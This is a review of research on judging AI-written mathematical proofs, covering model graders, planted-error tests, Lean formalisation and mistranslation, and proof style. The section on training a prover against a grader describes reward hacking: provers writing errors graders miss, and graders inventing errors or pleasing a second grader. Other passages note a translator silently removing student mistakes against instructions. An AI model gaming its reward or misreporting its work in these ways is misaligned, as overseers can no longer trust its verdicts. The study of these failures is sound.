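*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested cheap graders on the same 1,000 proofs, this time with reference solutions but no marking schemes. On a sample of 200, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts on whether to pass a proof 87.5% of the time and cost 32 cents in total. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time and cost $32.45. The difference in agreement is within the margin of error. Most of the proofs were wrong, so failing all of them would have given 71.5% agreement.

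Grayzel then ran three cheap models on the full set and compared two ways of combining their verdicts. The experts had passed 341 of the proofs and failed 659. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Grader | Wrong proofs passed (of 659) | Right proofs failed (of 341) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 183 | 16 | 80.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 38 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 64 | 87.3 |
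| Majority of the three | 107 | 30 | 86.3 |
| All three must pass it | 45 | 76 | 87.9 |

Requiring the graders to agree unanimously, rather than by majority, cut the number of wrong proofs that passed by more than half but rejected 46 more correct proofs. About one in seven of the proofs that passed was still wrong. Many of these 45 wrong proofs were near misses. The graders could only answer 0, 1, 6 or 7, but experts had given 32 of the proofs a 4 or 5 and the other 13 a 3 or less.

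Grayzel predicted that unanimity would also have the best overall agreement on 600 proofs set aside for a final check, but it tied with the other rules. On ProofBench, unanimity again passed fewer wrong proofs and rejected more correct ones. Gemma, the worst single grader on the first set, was the best on ProofBench. The trade-off between passing wrong proofs and rejecting correct ones therefore seems more dependable than any ranking of the graders.

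### University proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 272 problems from ten university subjects, at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models tried every problem, and 48 experts scored the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Seven models also graded the proofs, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had written some of them.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro was the best grader by this measure, but it still passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed.

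DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but about a fifth of its verdicts were wrong. It passed 39.6% of the wrong proofs and failed 12.3% of the right ones. Out of every 100 proofs, it wrongly passed about 13 and wrongly failed about 8, so these errors largely cancelled out in the overall pass rate.

Score inflation varied by subject. It peaked at 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 (about 2.5 points on a seven-point scale) for Llama 4 Maverick. The peaks for Qwen and Llama were in combinatorics. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 too low, apparently because they penalised proofs for omitting routine steps that experts did not require.

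The table shows how often the experts passed proofs by three of the models that wrote them.

| Model | Differential equations (%) | Graph theory (%) | Combinatorics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 100 | 89.5 | 72.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 15.8 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5 Pro, all subjects | 76.8 overall | | |

Combinatorics was the weakest subject for Gemini, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed only 9.1% of the combinatorics problems. These percentages are consistent with a set of 11 problems, in which case one proof would change a score by about nine points. Still, graders that are most lenient in a subject where models often fail will accept many incorrect proofs.

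The researchers also gave the graders two marking schemes. The expert version allows steps that a specialist would find trivial, and the course version penalises advanced theorems used without derivation. Switching to the course version lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts only from 0.69 to 0.67. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the grader largely applies its own standard of rigour. That seems plausible, but the experts marked only with the expert version, so nobody knows how much the scores of a grader that followed the course version should have changed. The result doesn't contradict ProofGrader's, because Ma and colleagues compared grading with a marking scheme to grading without one.

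### Errors planted in correct proofs

Experts can miss errors too, and a grader that misses the same ones will appear to be right. Ospanov and colleagues reduced this problem by planting the errors themselves. They took a correct solution to a 2025 USAMO problem, matched its parts to the marking scheme, chose a target score at random, and put errors in the parts whose points had to be lost to reach that score. Logical gaps were the most common planted error, followed by misapplied theorems. Two experts who scored the final 48 solutions agreed with a kappa of 0.76.

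The researchers tested 20 models, counting versions with and without thinking separately. All 20 marked the proofs using a reference solution and a marking scheme, and 14 also marked them without either. The table gives the average kappa over single attempts for some of the models.

| Grader | With reference material | Without |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
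| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Even when each model's score was the most common one from 16 attempts, no model reached a kappa of 0.70 with reference material, and the best kappa without it was 0.53. Some models did worse with the reference material. Ospanov and colleagues found that the smaller ones often couldn't follow the reference solution and made up claims about it.

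These results look much worse than Grayzel's, but the task is harder. A planted error sits in an otherwise expert solution, so the grader can't spot it from the quality of the writing, and the grader must also decide how many points to deduct. Grayzel's graders only had to choose between pass and fail, mostly on proofs that models had failed to complete. The sample here is also small, with 48 solutions to six problems, and planted errors may not resemble the ones models make.

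Without reference material, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several DeepSeek versions graded too harshly, whereas every grader on ProofBench was too generous. This is possibly because most of each damaged proof was still correct, so a grader that found the error but had no marking scheme might have taken off too many points.

TROJAN, the researchers' automated version of this process, can produce many more examples. Claude Opus 4.6 receives a target score for each part of a proof, plants errors to match, then criticises and revises the result. It stops after accepting the proof twice in a row or after five rounds. In a check of 50 such proofs, the intended score was within one point of the experts' score 83% of the time.

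The researchers also developed a grader that generates arguments for each score from 0 to 7 and repeatedly rates how fair they are, using most of its compute on the promising ones. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa to 0.63 but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash's at 0.66, the same as its best result from voting. The method needs a reference solution.

### Filtering proofs before experts read them

A grader can save experts time without being reliable enough to replace them. Nie and colleagues set a limit on the share of valid proofs a grader may reject, then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. If p is the share of proofs that are valid, the number an expert must read for each valid proof that survives is

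1 + (1 − p)(1 − r)/(p(1 − f)),

where r is the share of invalid proofs rejected and f is the share of valid proofs rejected.

On a set called Putnam100, repeated votes by gpt-oss-120b rejected 38.4% of invalid proofs when the grader was allowed to reject 5% of valid ones. Nie and colleagues' method rejected 70.4%. If one proof in 20 is valid, an expert reading only the proofs the grader accepts would have to read about 13 to find a valid one with the first method, and about seven with the second.

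Their method uses the fact that checking a suspected error is easier than finding one. One component searches smaller and smaller parts of the proof for possible errors, and another identifies the fatal ones. On research problems, gpt-oss-120b ranked an invalid proof as more suspect than a valid one about 68% of the time. When it ranked suspected errors instead of proofs, it placed a fatal error above a harmless or imaginary one about 90% of the time.

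Compared with voting, the method reduced the number of invalid proofs for experts to read by an average of 46% across the benchmarks. Training the component that judges errors raised the reduction to 57%. The graders had no reference solutions, so this approach suits new problems better than ProofGrader. But the researchers chose the rejection threshold using proofs whose validity they already knew. On a new kind of problem, the same threshold might reject more valid proofs than intended.

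The Ramanujan Challenge, a contest on research-level number theory, tested graders on real submissions. It received 228 of them, containing 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of supporting code. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that runs the code, summarises the code and the written proof separately, and looks for conflicts between the two. A grader then labels each part correct, partial or seriously flawed.

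The researchers compared Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna with and without the pipeline. The percentages below combine the results of the three graders. Wrong acceptances are a share of all verdicts, not just of verdicts on wrong proofs.

| | Written proofs, without | Written proofs, with | Code, without | Code, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human verdicts | 66.2 | 63.3 | 54.2 | 63.3 |
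| Wrongly accepted as correct | 7.1 | 4.9 | 23.6 | 11.7 |

The pipeline helped in both respects for code, but for written proofs it mainly made the graders stricter, and they rejected more correct proofs. Even with recent graders and help from code, about a third of the verdicts on written proofs differed from the human reviewers'. The reviewers had read AI summaries before giving their verdicts, which may have brought their judgements closer to the models'.

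### Training a prover against a grader

Developers can also use a grader's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. A prover trained this way might learn to write better proofs or to write errors that the grader misses.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a grader on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The grader's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's score and s′ was its own. A grader could therefore get the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the errors it listed were imaginary.

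To close this loophole, experts scored the grader's written analyses, and the researchers trained a second grader to do the same. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second's score, so the first no longer gained by inventing errors. The second grader's average score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores were as accurate as before. But because the second grader's scores also affected the reward, some of the improvement may come from the first grader learning to write analyses that the second scores highly.

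The prover writes a proof and an assessment of that proof. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the assessment makes up the other 24%.

| What the prover writes | Reward |
|---|---|
| A correct proof, assessed as correct | 1.00 |
| A correct proof, assessed as fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| A fatally flawed proof, with the flaws correctly identified | 0.24 |
| A fatally flawed proof, assessed as correct | 0 |

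The prover therefore gets a positive score for admitting failure and a score of 0 for falsely claiming success, provided the grader notices the flaw. If the grader misses it, the false proof gets a score of 1.

As the prover improved, Shao and colleagues kept retraining the grader on the prover's new proofs. In the last two rounds, they labelled these proofs automatically. The grader analysed each proof many times, and further checks confirmed or dismissed the errors it reported. If no errors were confirmed, the proof was labelled correct.

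This procedure deals well with errors that the grader invents, and repeated analyses catch errors that it detects only occasionally. But a proof with an error that the grader always misses enters the training data labelled as correct. The researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

Human experts provided better evidence by grading the finished system's best proofs. They gave full marks on five of the six IMO 2025 problems and 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam. A prover that had mainly learned to fool its grader would not have scored so well. But the system chose these proofs after an extensive search, so the experts' scores don't show how often a proof from a single attempt is wrong when the model grader rates it highly.

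Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a much smaller prover, with 4 billion parameters, and took a different precaution by using separate models to grade the training and the final tests. The training grader was gpt-oss-20b, with a marking scheme for each problem. They chose it because it did nearly as well as gpt-oss-120b in preliminary tests and was faster. Gemini 3 Pro graded the final tests. A prover that had merely learned the quirks of gpt-oss-20b should have scored lower with Gemini.

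The prover learned from proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised its score on ProofBench from 33.3% to 44.9%, but its score on Luong and colleagues' proof-writing test rose only from 39.5% to 40.0%. The marking schemes used in training followed ProofBench's format, so the prover may have partly learned what that kind of scheme rewards.

An experienced evaluator on the team also read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the prover was exploiting the Gemini grader. The evaluator and Gemini disagreed substantially on only one proof, which the prover wrote with a harness for an IMO 2025 problem. The proof relied on heavy calculation, and the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps. Other models had tried similar approaches, so Qu and colleagues don't think the prover was deliberately exploiting the grader. But if a grader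 regularly misses errors in long calculations, reinforcement learning will reward those errors even if the prover has no intention of exploiting the grader.

### When to rely on a model grader

Model graders are cheap. First Proof needed thirty specialists for two days to review 39 solutions in June. At the prices Grayzel paid, gpt-oss-120b could mark 39 olympiad proofs for about six cents. On olympiad problems with reference material, the best model graders also come fairly close to agreeing with experts as much as experts agree with each other.

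The evidence that models favour their own proofs is mixed, and general leniency seems to be the bigger problem. In Ma and colleagues' test, Gemini gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many and o3's proofs 0.09 too few. DeepSeek-R1 over-marked its own proofs by 0.99 points and Gemini's by almost as much, while o3 under-marked its own. All three graders marked Gemini's proofs more generously than o3's, so Gemini's proofs may be easy to overrate. After allowing for the quality of the proofs, Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no self-preference, at most 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1.

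Dependence on reference solutions is harder to avoid. Competition organizers can supply them, but a mathematician working on an open problem can't. The lack of a reference also matters most where correct proofs are rare. Suppose that one in 100 attempts at a hard problem is correct, and that Grayzel's unanimous panel performs as well on these attempts as it did on olympiad proofs with references. Out of 10,000 attempts, it would pass about 78 of the 100 correct proofs and about 676 of the 9,900 wrong ones. About nine in ten of the proofs that passed would be wrong, so an expert would still have to read them, but that would mean reading about 754 proofs instead of 10,000.

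## Proof assistants as judges of written proofs

A proof assistant checks every step, whereas a model grader can pass a wrong proof because it missed an error. But somebody first has to translate the written proof into the assistant's formal language, and the translation can go wrong in many ways. Recent work on AI-written proofs mostly uses the proof assistant Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

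In Lean, the theorem that the sum of two odd integers is even can look like this:

```
theorem odd_add_odd (x y : Int)
    (hx : ∃ m : Int, x = 2 * m + 1)
    (hy : ∃ n : Int, y = 2 * n + 1) :
    ∃ k : Int, x + y = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hx
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hy
  exact ⟨m + n + 1, by omega⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists". Everything before `:= by` is the formal statement. It consists of two integers x and y, the hypotheses hx and hy that x and y are odd, and the conclusion that x + y equals 2k for some integer k. The last three lines are the proof. The first two name the m and n that the hypotheses provide. The final line sets k to m + n + 1 and uses `omega`, a command for simple arithmetic with whole numbers, to do the algebra.

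Commands like `omega` are called tactics. A tactic constructs a proof term, an expression in Lean's core language that spells out the whole argument. Here the term is a function that takes x, y and the two hypotheses and returns the number m + n + 1 paired with a proof that x + y is twice that number. A small program called the kernel works out what the term proves, and Lean accepts the theorem only if this matches its statement. If a faulty tactic builds a bad term, the kernel rejects it, so users have to trust the kernel but not the much larger body of software around it.

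A proof can also rest on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones. Anyone can declare more, and declaring the theorem itself as an axiom lets them "prove" it in one line. The placeholder `sorry` also lets a file compile with a proof missing, although Lean normally prints a warning. The command `#print axioms` shows both by listing the axioms a theorem depends on.

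The kernel can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a soundness bug, the kind that could let a false statement through. Checking a proof can also take more memory than a reader has. Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. The post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, and would make no claims about the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

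### From a written proof to a verdict

Translating written proofs into a form that a proof assistant can check used to be slow. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a team of mathematicians checked a proof at Peter Scholze's suggestion between December 2020 and July 2022. Language models have made translation much faster. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports formalising a 145-page paper of his own in about 36 hours.

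She and Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, describe software that takes statistics papers through four stages, with a different language model agent for each kind of work:

1. One agent translates the statement into Lean.
2. The same agent writes an outline with one formal claim for each step of the paper's proof, using `sorry` for the missing arguments. A second agent compares the statement and the outline with the paper. The software then records a fingerprint of the approved statement, so that nobody can change it unnoticed.
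3. A third agent fills in the omitted detail, following the paper's own route. If it can't justify a step, it marks the gap and goes on to the next.
4. An auditor recompiles everything and checks the fingerprint, the axioms and the absence of `sorry`.

Success or failure at each stage has a different meaning for the original text.

| Stage | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
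| Translate the statement | The statement is well-formed Lean, but it may mean something else | Often only that Lean's library lacks a definition |
| Translate the steps | Each written step has a formal counterpart | A step may be too vague to state precisely |
| Fill in omitted detail | An argument for the step exists | The step may be false, or the prover may not be good enough |
| Compile without placeholders | The formal statement is a theorem, given the axioms | The code has a fault, perhaps unrelated to the mathematics |

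In one demonstration, KAPPA received the false lemma that x² ≥ x for every real number x. The written proof relied on the claim that x and x − 1 always have the same sign. The proving agent couldn't justify that step, which alone would have been weak evidence of an error. But another agent then proved in Lean that the lemma fails at x = 1/2, so the written proof is wrong.

Other failures come from the translation. When KAPPA checked the corrected version of a paper on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, it reached no verdict on one theorem. The theorem relied on a result whose Lean version had a condition that isn't in the paper, and KAPPA's report attributes this to the translation. *Magenta* (2026) also separates coding faults from mathematical ones, and instructs its classifier to label ambiguous cases as coding faults. This avoids labeling sound mathematics as wrong, but some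 real mathematical errors will be labeled as coding faults.

A compiled proof can mislead too, because it may repair an error in the written argument. One of KAPPA's test papers, on heavy-tailed distributions, has a true main theorem but a faulty published proof. The proof drops a term that is never positive and treats what remains as a lower bound, although dropping such a term can only increase the total. The conclusion follows from the line before the mistake by a short calculation, so a prover that could choose its own steps might well have proved the theorem without revealing the mistake. KAPPA caught it because its prover has to follow the paper's steps.

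She and Wang tested KAPPA on three published papers with known corrections. It found the published error in each paper, along with nine other problems that they confirmed by hand, and they found no false alarms. The test was favourable because they chose the papers knowing the corrections, two of which were public before the models' training data ended. They also gave the papers to Claude Opus 5.5 with Lean but without KAPPA's procedure. KAPPA classified all 23 results correctly and Claude classified 20 correctly, but six of Claude's verdicts rested on a hidden assumption, a narrower statement or no Lean code.

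Silent repairs are a particular problem when the text contains errors. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs step by step. Experts judged its handling unfaithful for 2% of the correct steps and 18% of the incorrect ones (22 of 117). In many of these 22 cases, Lean wouldn't compile the step with the student's mistake in it, and the system's automatic repairs removed the mistake despite instructions to preserve it. A translator can therefore be accurate on average but unreliable on incorrect steps, which are the ones a marker needs to find.

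*AIProver* (2026) uses a checklist to test whether the Lean version follows the written proof. The Lean version must include every lemma in the written proof and use it for the same purpose. It must also keep any induction as an induction, and it can't cite a library theorem in place of an argument that the written proof gives.

### Certificates for the wrong theorem

Recall the invalid proof that used one letter, m, for both odd numbers. Someone could translate it like this:

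```
theorem odd_add_odd' (x y : Int)
    (h : ∃ m : Int, x = 2 * m + 1 ∧ y = 2 * m + 1) :
    ∃ k : Int, x + y = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hx, hy⟩ := h
  exact ⟨2 * m + 1, by omega⟩
```

This proof is correct and has the same conclusion as before. But the hypothesis now makes x and y equal, so the theorem is only that twice an odd number is even. The error in the written proof is now in the formal statement, where the kernel cannot detect it.

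Dropping a hypothesis can instead make the theorem false. Without hy, the theorem would be that x + y is even for any integer y, which is false when x = 1 and y = 0. Nobody can prove that, so someone should notice the mistake when the proof fails.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example of a mistranslation. A nonempty set of invertible matrices that is closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix, but the translation into Lean omitted the condition that the matrices be invertible. Mathlib, Lean's main library, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so a set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the formal hypotheses but doesn't contain the identity.

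In another of their examples, the translation contains a condition that every function satisfies. An analytic function that is never zero on a region has a logarithm there exactly when it sends every loop in the region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The translation required only that some shrinkable loop exist at the right point, and a constant loop at that point always meets this requirement. The formal statement therefore wrongly implies that g(z) = z has a logarithm on the plane without zero.

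Contradictory hypotheses are worse, because anything follows from them. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found an example in a problem about the smallest period of a sequence. The formal version required that no smaller number be a period, including 0, which is trivially a period of every sequence. No sequence could meet this requirement, so a prover could derive the conclusion without doing any of the intended mathematics.

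### Mismatch rates and ways to find mismatches

Zhang and colleagues had models translate, but not prove, 227 statements from university textbooks to measure how often a translation compiles but doesn't match the original statement. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each compiling translation matched. Further review separated translation errors from the judges' mistakes and from defects in the textbook statements.

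| Translator | Compiled (%) | Accepted as matching (%) | Rejections that were translation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8 | 19.8 | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 with search and compiler feedback | 87.2 | 57.7 | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3 | 83.3 | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0 | 83.3 | 3 of 29 |

When GPT-5.2 had tools, at least 27% of its translations that compiled were wrong. Compiler feedback accounted for most of the increase in valid Lean, but nearly half of the extra translations it produced failed the matching test, which can happen when the model changes the theorem to remove an error.

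The newer models do much better, with confirmed errors in only 0.5% and 1.4% of their compiling translations. These figures are lower bounds, because GPT-5.2 was the only judge and the translations it accepted received no further review. The reviewers were also models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which reviewed its own translations. Both translators may have seen the textbooks in training. Human reviewers also disagree about whether a translation matches the original, and pairs of them gave the same verdict on only 70–75% of rejected translations.

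Research statements are harder to check than textbook ones because Mathlib often lacks the definitions they need. According to Xena, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully, and considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is reasonable evidence, since many wrong definitions would make the theorem false and therefore unprovable, but it can't rule out definitions that make the theorem too easy to prove.

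Researchers have developed several ways to find mismatches:

- Automatic checkers look for known traps. In Lean, for example, 2/0 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 for natural numbers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran such checkers on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. Lean could certify 398 of the defects. About half of those were axioms or placeholders in one benchmark, and the versions overlap, so the count doesn't give an error rate.
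- If a problem should have one answer and Lean accepts proofs of two, the formal statement must be wrong. In one experiment in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), this test flagged 5.4% of statements. Only 46% had any provable answer, so about one in eight of those had at least two. The test can't catch a wrong statement with a single provable answer.
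- Lean can sometimes prove that two translations imply each other. Zhang and colleagues obtained such proofs for 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations. The other 70 are unresolved and not necessarily different, and two equivalent translations may share a mistake.
- Models can compare the written and formal statements. On a set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

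Fixing a mismatch between a problem's written and formal statements sometimes means changing the written one. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some problems in the miniF2F benchmark gave the solution in the Lean statement but not in the written one. Proving a given answer is easier than finding one, so the researchers released one version of the benchmark that adds the solution to the written statements and another that removes it from the Lean statements.

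*Beyond Correctness* (2026) argues that no automatic test can replace a human audit. Its examples of files that compile include an empty file, one that defines "congruent number" as `True`, and one with a correct definition but no theorem. A program can easily reject an empty file, but not every definition a mathematician would find absurd.

### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company is sharing Lean formalisations of many of the proofs and will add more as it obtains them. The repository's description, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

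OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. The repository's history attributes all three withdrawals to one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research at the frontier.

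None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal checking prevents such errors, because the three withdrawals had the same cause and more than half of all the papers lacked Lean code.

Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results came with complete Lean certificates, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. On 12 November, Xena counted 290 results with Lean code and reported that in about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Some of the certificates that Leech and colleagues counted as complete therefore probably weren't. The post adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and suggests that the company published before some of the formalisations were finished.

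One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result but not the full conjecture. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis also proves less than the paper claims.

A 199-page paper at the other extreme proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes only nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. This leaves little room for a mismatch between the formal statement and the written one.

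Most of the code falls between these cases. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, although Xena's author saw no reason to expect mismatches.

### What a certificate leaves to other judges

Xena describes people who regard any paper with Lean code as definitely correct. If the code compiles without extra axioms or placeholders, they are very nearly right about the formal statement, because only a fault in Lean itself could make the check wrong. No panel of experts or model graders offers comparable assurance.

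Formal checking can also find errors that other judges miss. GPT-5.6 Sol formalised *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) at its author's request. Within a day, this exposed gaps that several AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. But in the finished code, two branches of the main theorem still depended on extra hypotheses. Nobody had derived these from the paper's assumptions, and the author could discover this only by comparing the code with the manuscript.

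The written argument needs a separate check even when the statements match. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten earlier results, all with formal proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of them and found no confirmed substantive error in a main result. Yet one specialist recommended major revision of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture because its analytic passages were too compressed for a reader to verify independently. People had prepared the manuscripts with help from OpenAI's model, which then formalised the results, so the Lean proof might contain detail that the chapter lacks, which would support the theorem without making the chapter easier to verify.

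Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish the published theorem from the achievement its authors claim. Lean can't determine whether a result is new, important or properly credited. A certificate also doesn't help readers understand the result, and Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) calls belief based on Lean alone "basically an appeal to authority".

A certificate can still save a referee a great deal of work. Someone who wants to know only whether the zeta result is true can compile the code and read nine lines instead of 199 pages. But mathematicians also use lemmas from the papers they read. If the Lean proof differs from the written one, a lemma in the manuscript could be false even though the theorem is true, and an author who later cites that lemma could not learn of the error from the certificate.

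## Whether people can read and use the proofs

Lean can certify a theorem that nobody understands, and some correct proofs in English are nearly as hard to learn from. At least two of the proofs that First Proof's reviewers passed in October got negative marks for exposition. Calling a proof "human-readable" runs together several questions:

- Can a specialist follow each step?
- Can a reader find the main idea?
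- Can a reader check the whole proof in a reasonable time?
- Does the reader learn something that helps with other problems?

The theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n² shows how the answers can differ. One proof notes that 1 = 1², and that if the first n odd numbers add up to n², adding the next one gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². Anyone who knows some algebra can check this in seconds, but may still not see what odd numbers have to do with squares. Another proof cuts a square grid of dots into L-shaped layers around one corner. The layers contain 1, 3, 5, … dots, which shows why the sum is a square, and cutting a figure into layers works for other sums too. A third kind of proof might have a clear idea and easy steps but split the problem into 100,000 cases, which nobody would want to check by hand.

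### ProofRank's five measures

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov and colleagues introduce ProofRank, which compares the style of correct proofs by different models. Its 382 problems come from school-level competitions. All have a definite final answer, which makes wrong solutions easier to catch, but the models must still write a full proof. A grader, gpt-oss-120b, checks the answer and then whether each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. ProofRank compares two models on a problem only if both proved it correctly.

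It has five measures:

- Conciseness is how little of the text one could cut without changing the argument.
- Computational ease is how well the proof avoids long calculations and lists of cases.
- Cognitive simplicity is how easy the argument is to follow, given its techniques and the number of connections that aren't obvious.
- Diversity is how much a model's methods vary over several attempts at one problem.
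- Adaptivity is whether the model can write a correct proof by a method the user asks for.

To measure conciseness, a language model shortens each proof as far as it can while keeping the logic the same. The compressibility ratio is then

C = words in the original ÷ words in the shortened version.

Suppose one proof has 700 words and shrinks to 200, and another has 900 words and shrinks to 750. The ratios of original to shortened length are 3.5 and 1.2, so the second proof counts as more concise, even though it is longer, because less of it is padding. If the ratios differ by no more than 10% of the larger one, the proofs tie. Only English words count, so formulas do not affect the ratio.

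For computational ease and cognitive simplicity, gpt-oss-120b reads two correct proofs of the same result and picks the better one on that measure.

The diversity test uses the 119 problems for which people have published at least three kinds of solution. Each model writes four solutions, and gpt-oss-120b groups the correct ones by technique. The score is the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the model's correct solutions in each group. Four correct solutions by one method score 0, a three-to-one split scores 0.56, and four different methods score 1.39. The adaptivity test covers 445 requested methods on 237 problems.

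Petrov and colleagues regard adaptivity as the only quality that every reader would want more of. An expert may prefer a compressed argument that a student could not follow, and a proof full of calculation is tedious but less likely to skip a small, important step.

### Differences between models and the cost of asking for style

The researchers turned the comparisons into ratings. A model with a 400-point lead over another should win about 73% of comparisons between them. The table gives the ratings of seven of the models.

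| Model | Problems correct (%) | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4 | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1135 | 1619 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 1236 | 1484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0 | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1246 | 1431 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7 | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1287 | 1264 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1 | 850 | 829 | 1182 | 1132 | 1139 |
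| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9 | 1144 | 988 | 1266 | 1311 | 1049 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3 | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1175 | 1011 |

The models differ most in conciseness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs are on average 3.5 times as long as they need to be, partly because the model keeps restating the goal and restates the result at the end. Gemini is expected to lose to DeepSeek-V4-Pro on conciseness in about 99% of comparisons. On cognitive simplicity, even the top model is expected to beat the bottom one only 65% of the time. The models may be that similar, or the grader may not be good at telling which argument is easier to follow.

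The three most accurate models have the top ratings on every measure except diversity. Among the other models, accuracy predicts the ratings poorly. Qwen3.5-397B solved the fewest problems of the 13 main models but came fourth for computational ease, largely because it looks for elegant ideas in geometry where other models calculate. The rank correlation between accuracy and adaptivity across all 13 models is 0.89, as expected, since adaptivity counts only correct proofs. For the other four measures, the correlation with accuracy is between 0.2 and 0.4.

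Models can change their style on request, but they then make more mistakes. The table shows the effect of four instructions on 11 models.

| Instruction | Median change in rating | Median change in accuracy (points) | Worst change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an easier argument | +66 | −1.8 | −14.7 |
| Use less calculation | +250 | −2.3 | −13.4 |
| Be concise (mild) | +634 | −5.5 | −15.6 |
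| Be concise (strong) | +1,114 | −10.9 | −31.7 |

Models told to be brief often leave out a step that needs proof or state it without proving it. It may be safer to ask for a complete proof first and then shorten it, although somebody would have to check that the short version is still complete.

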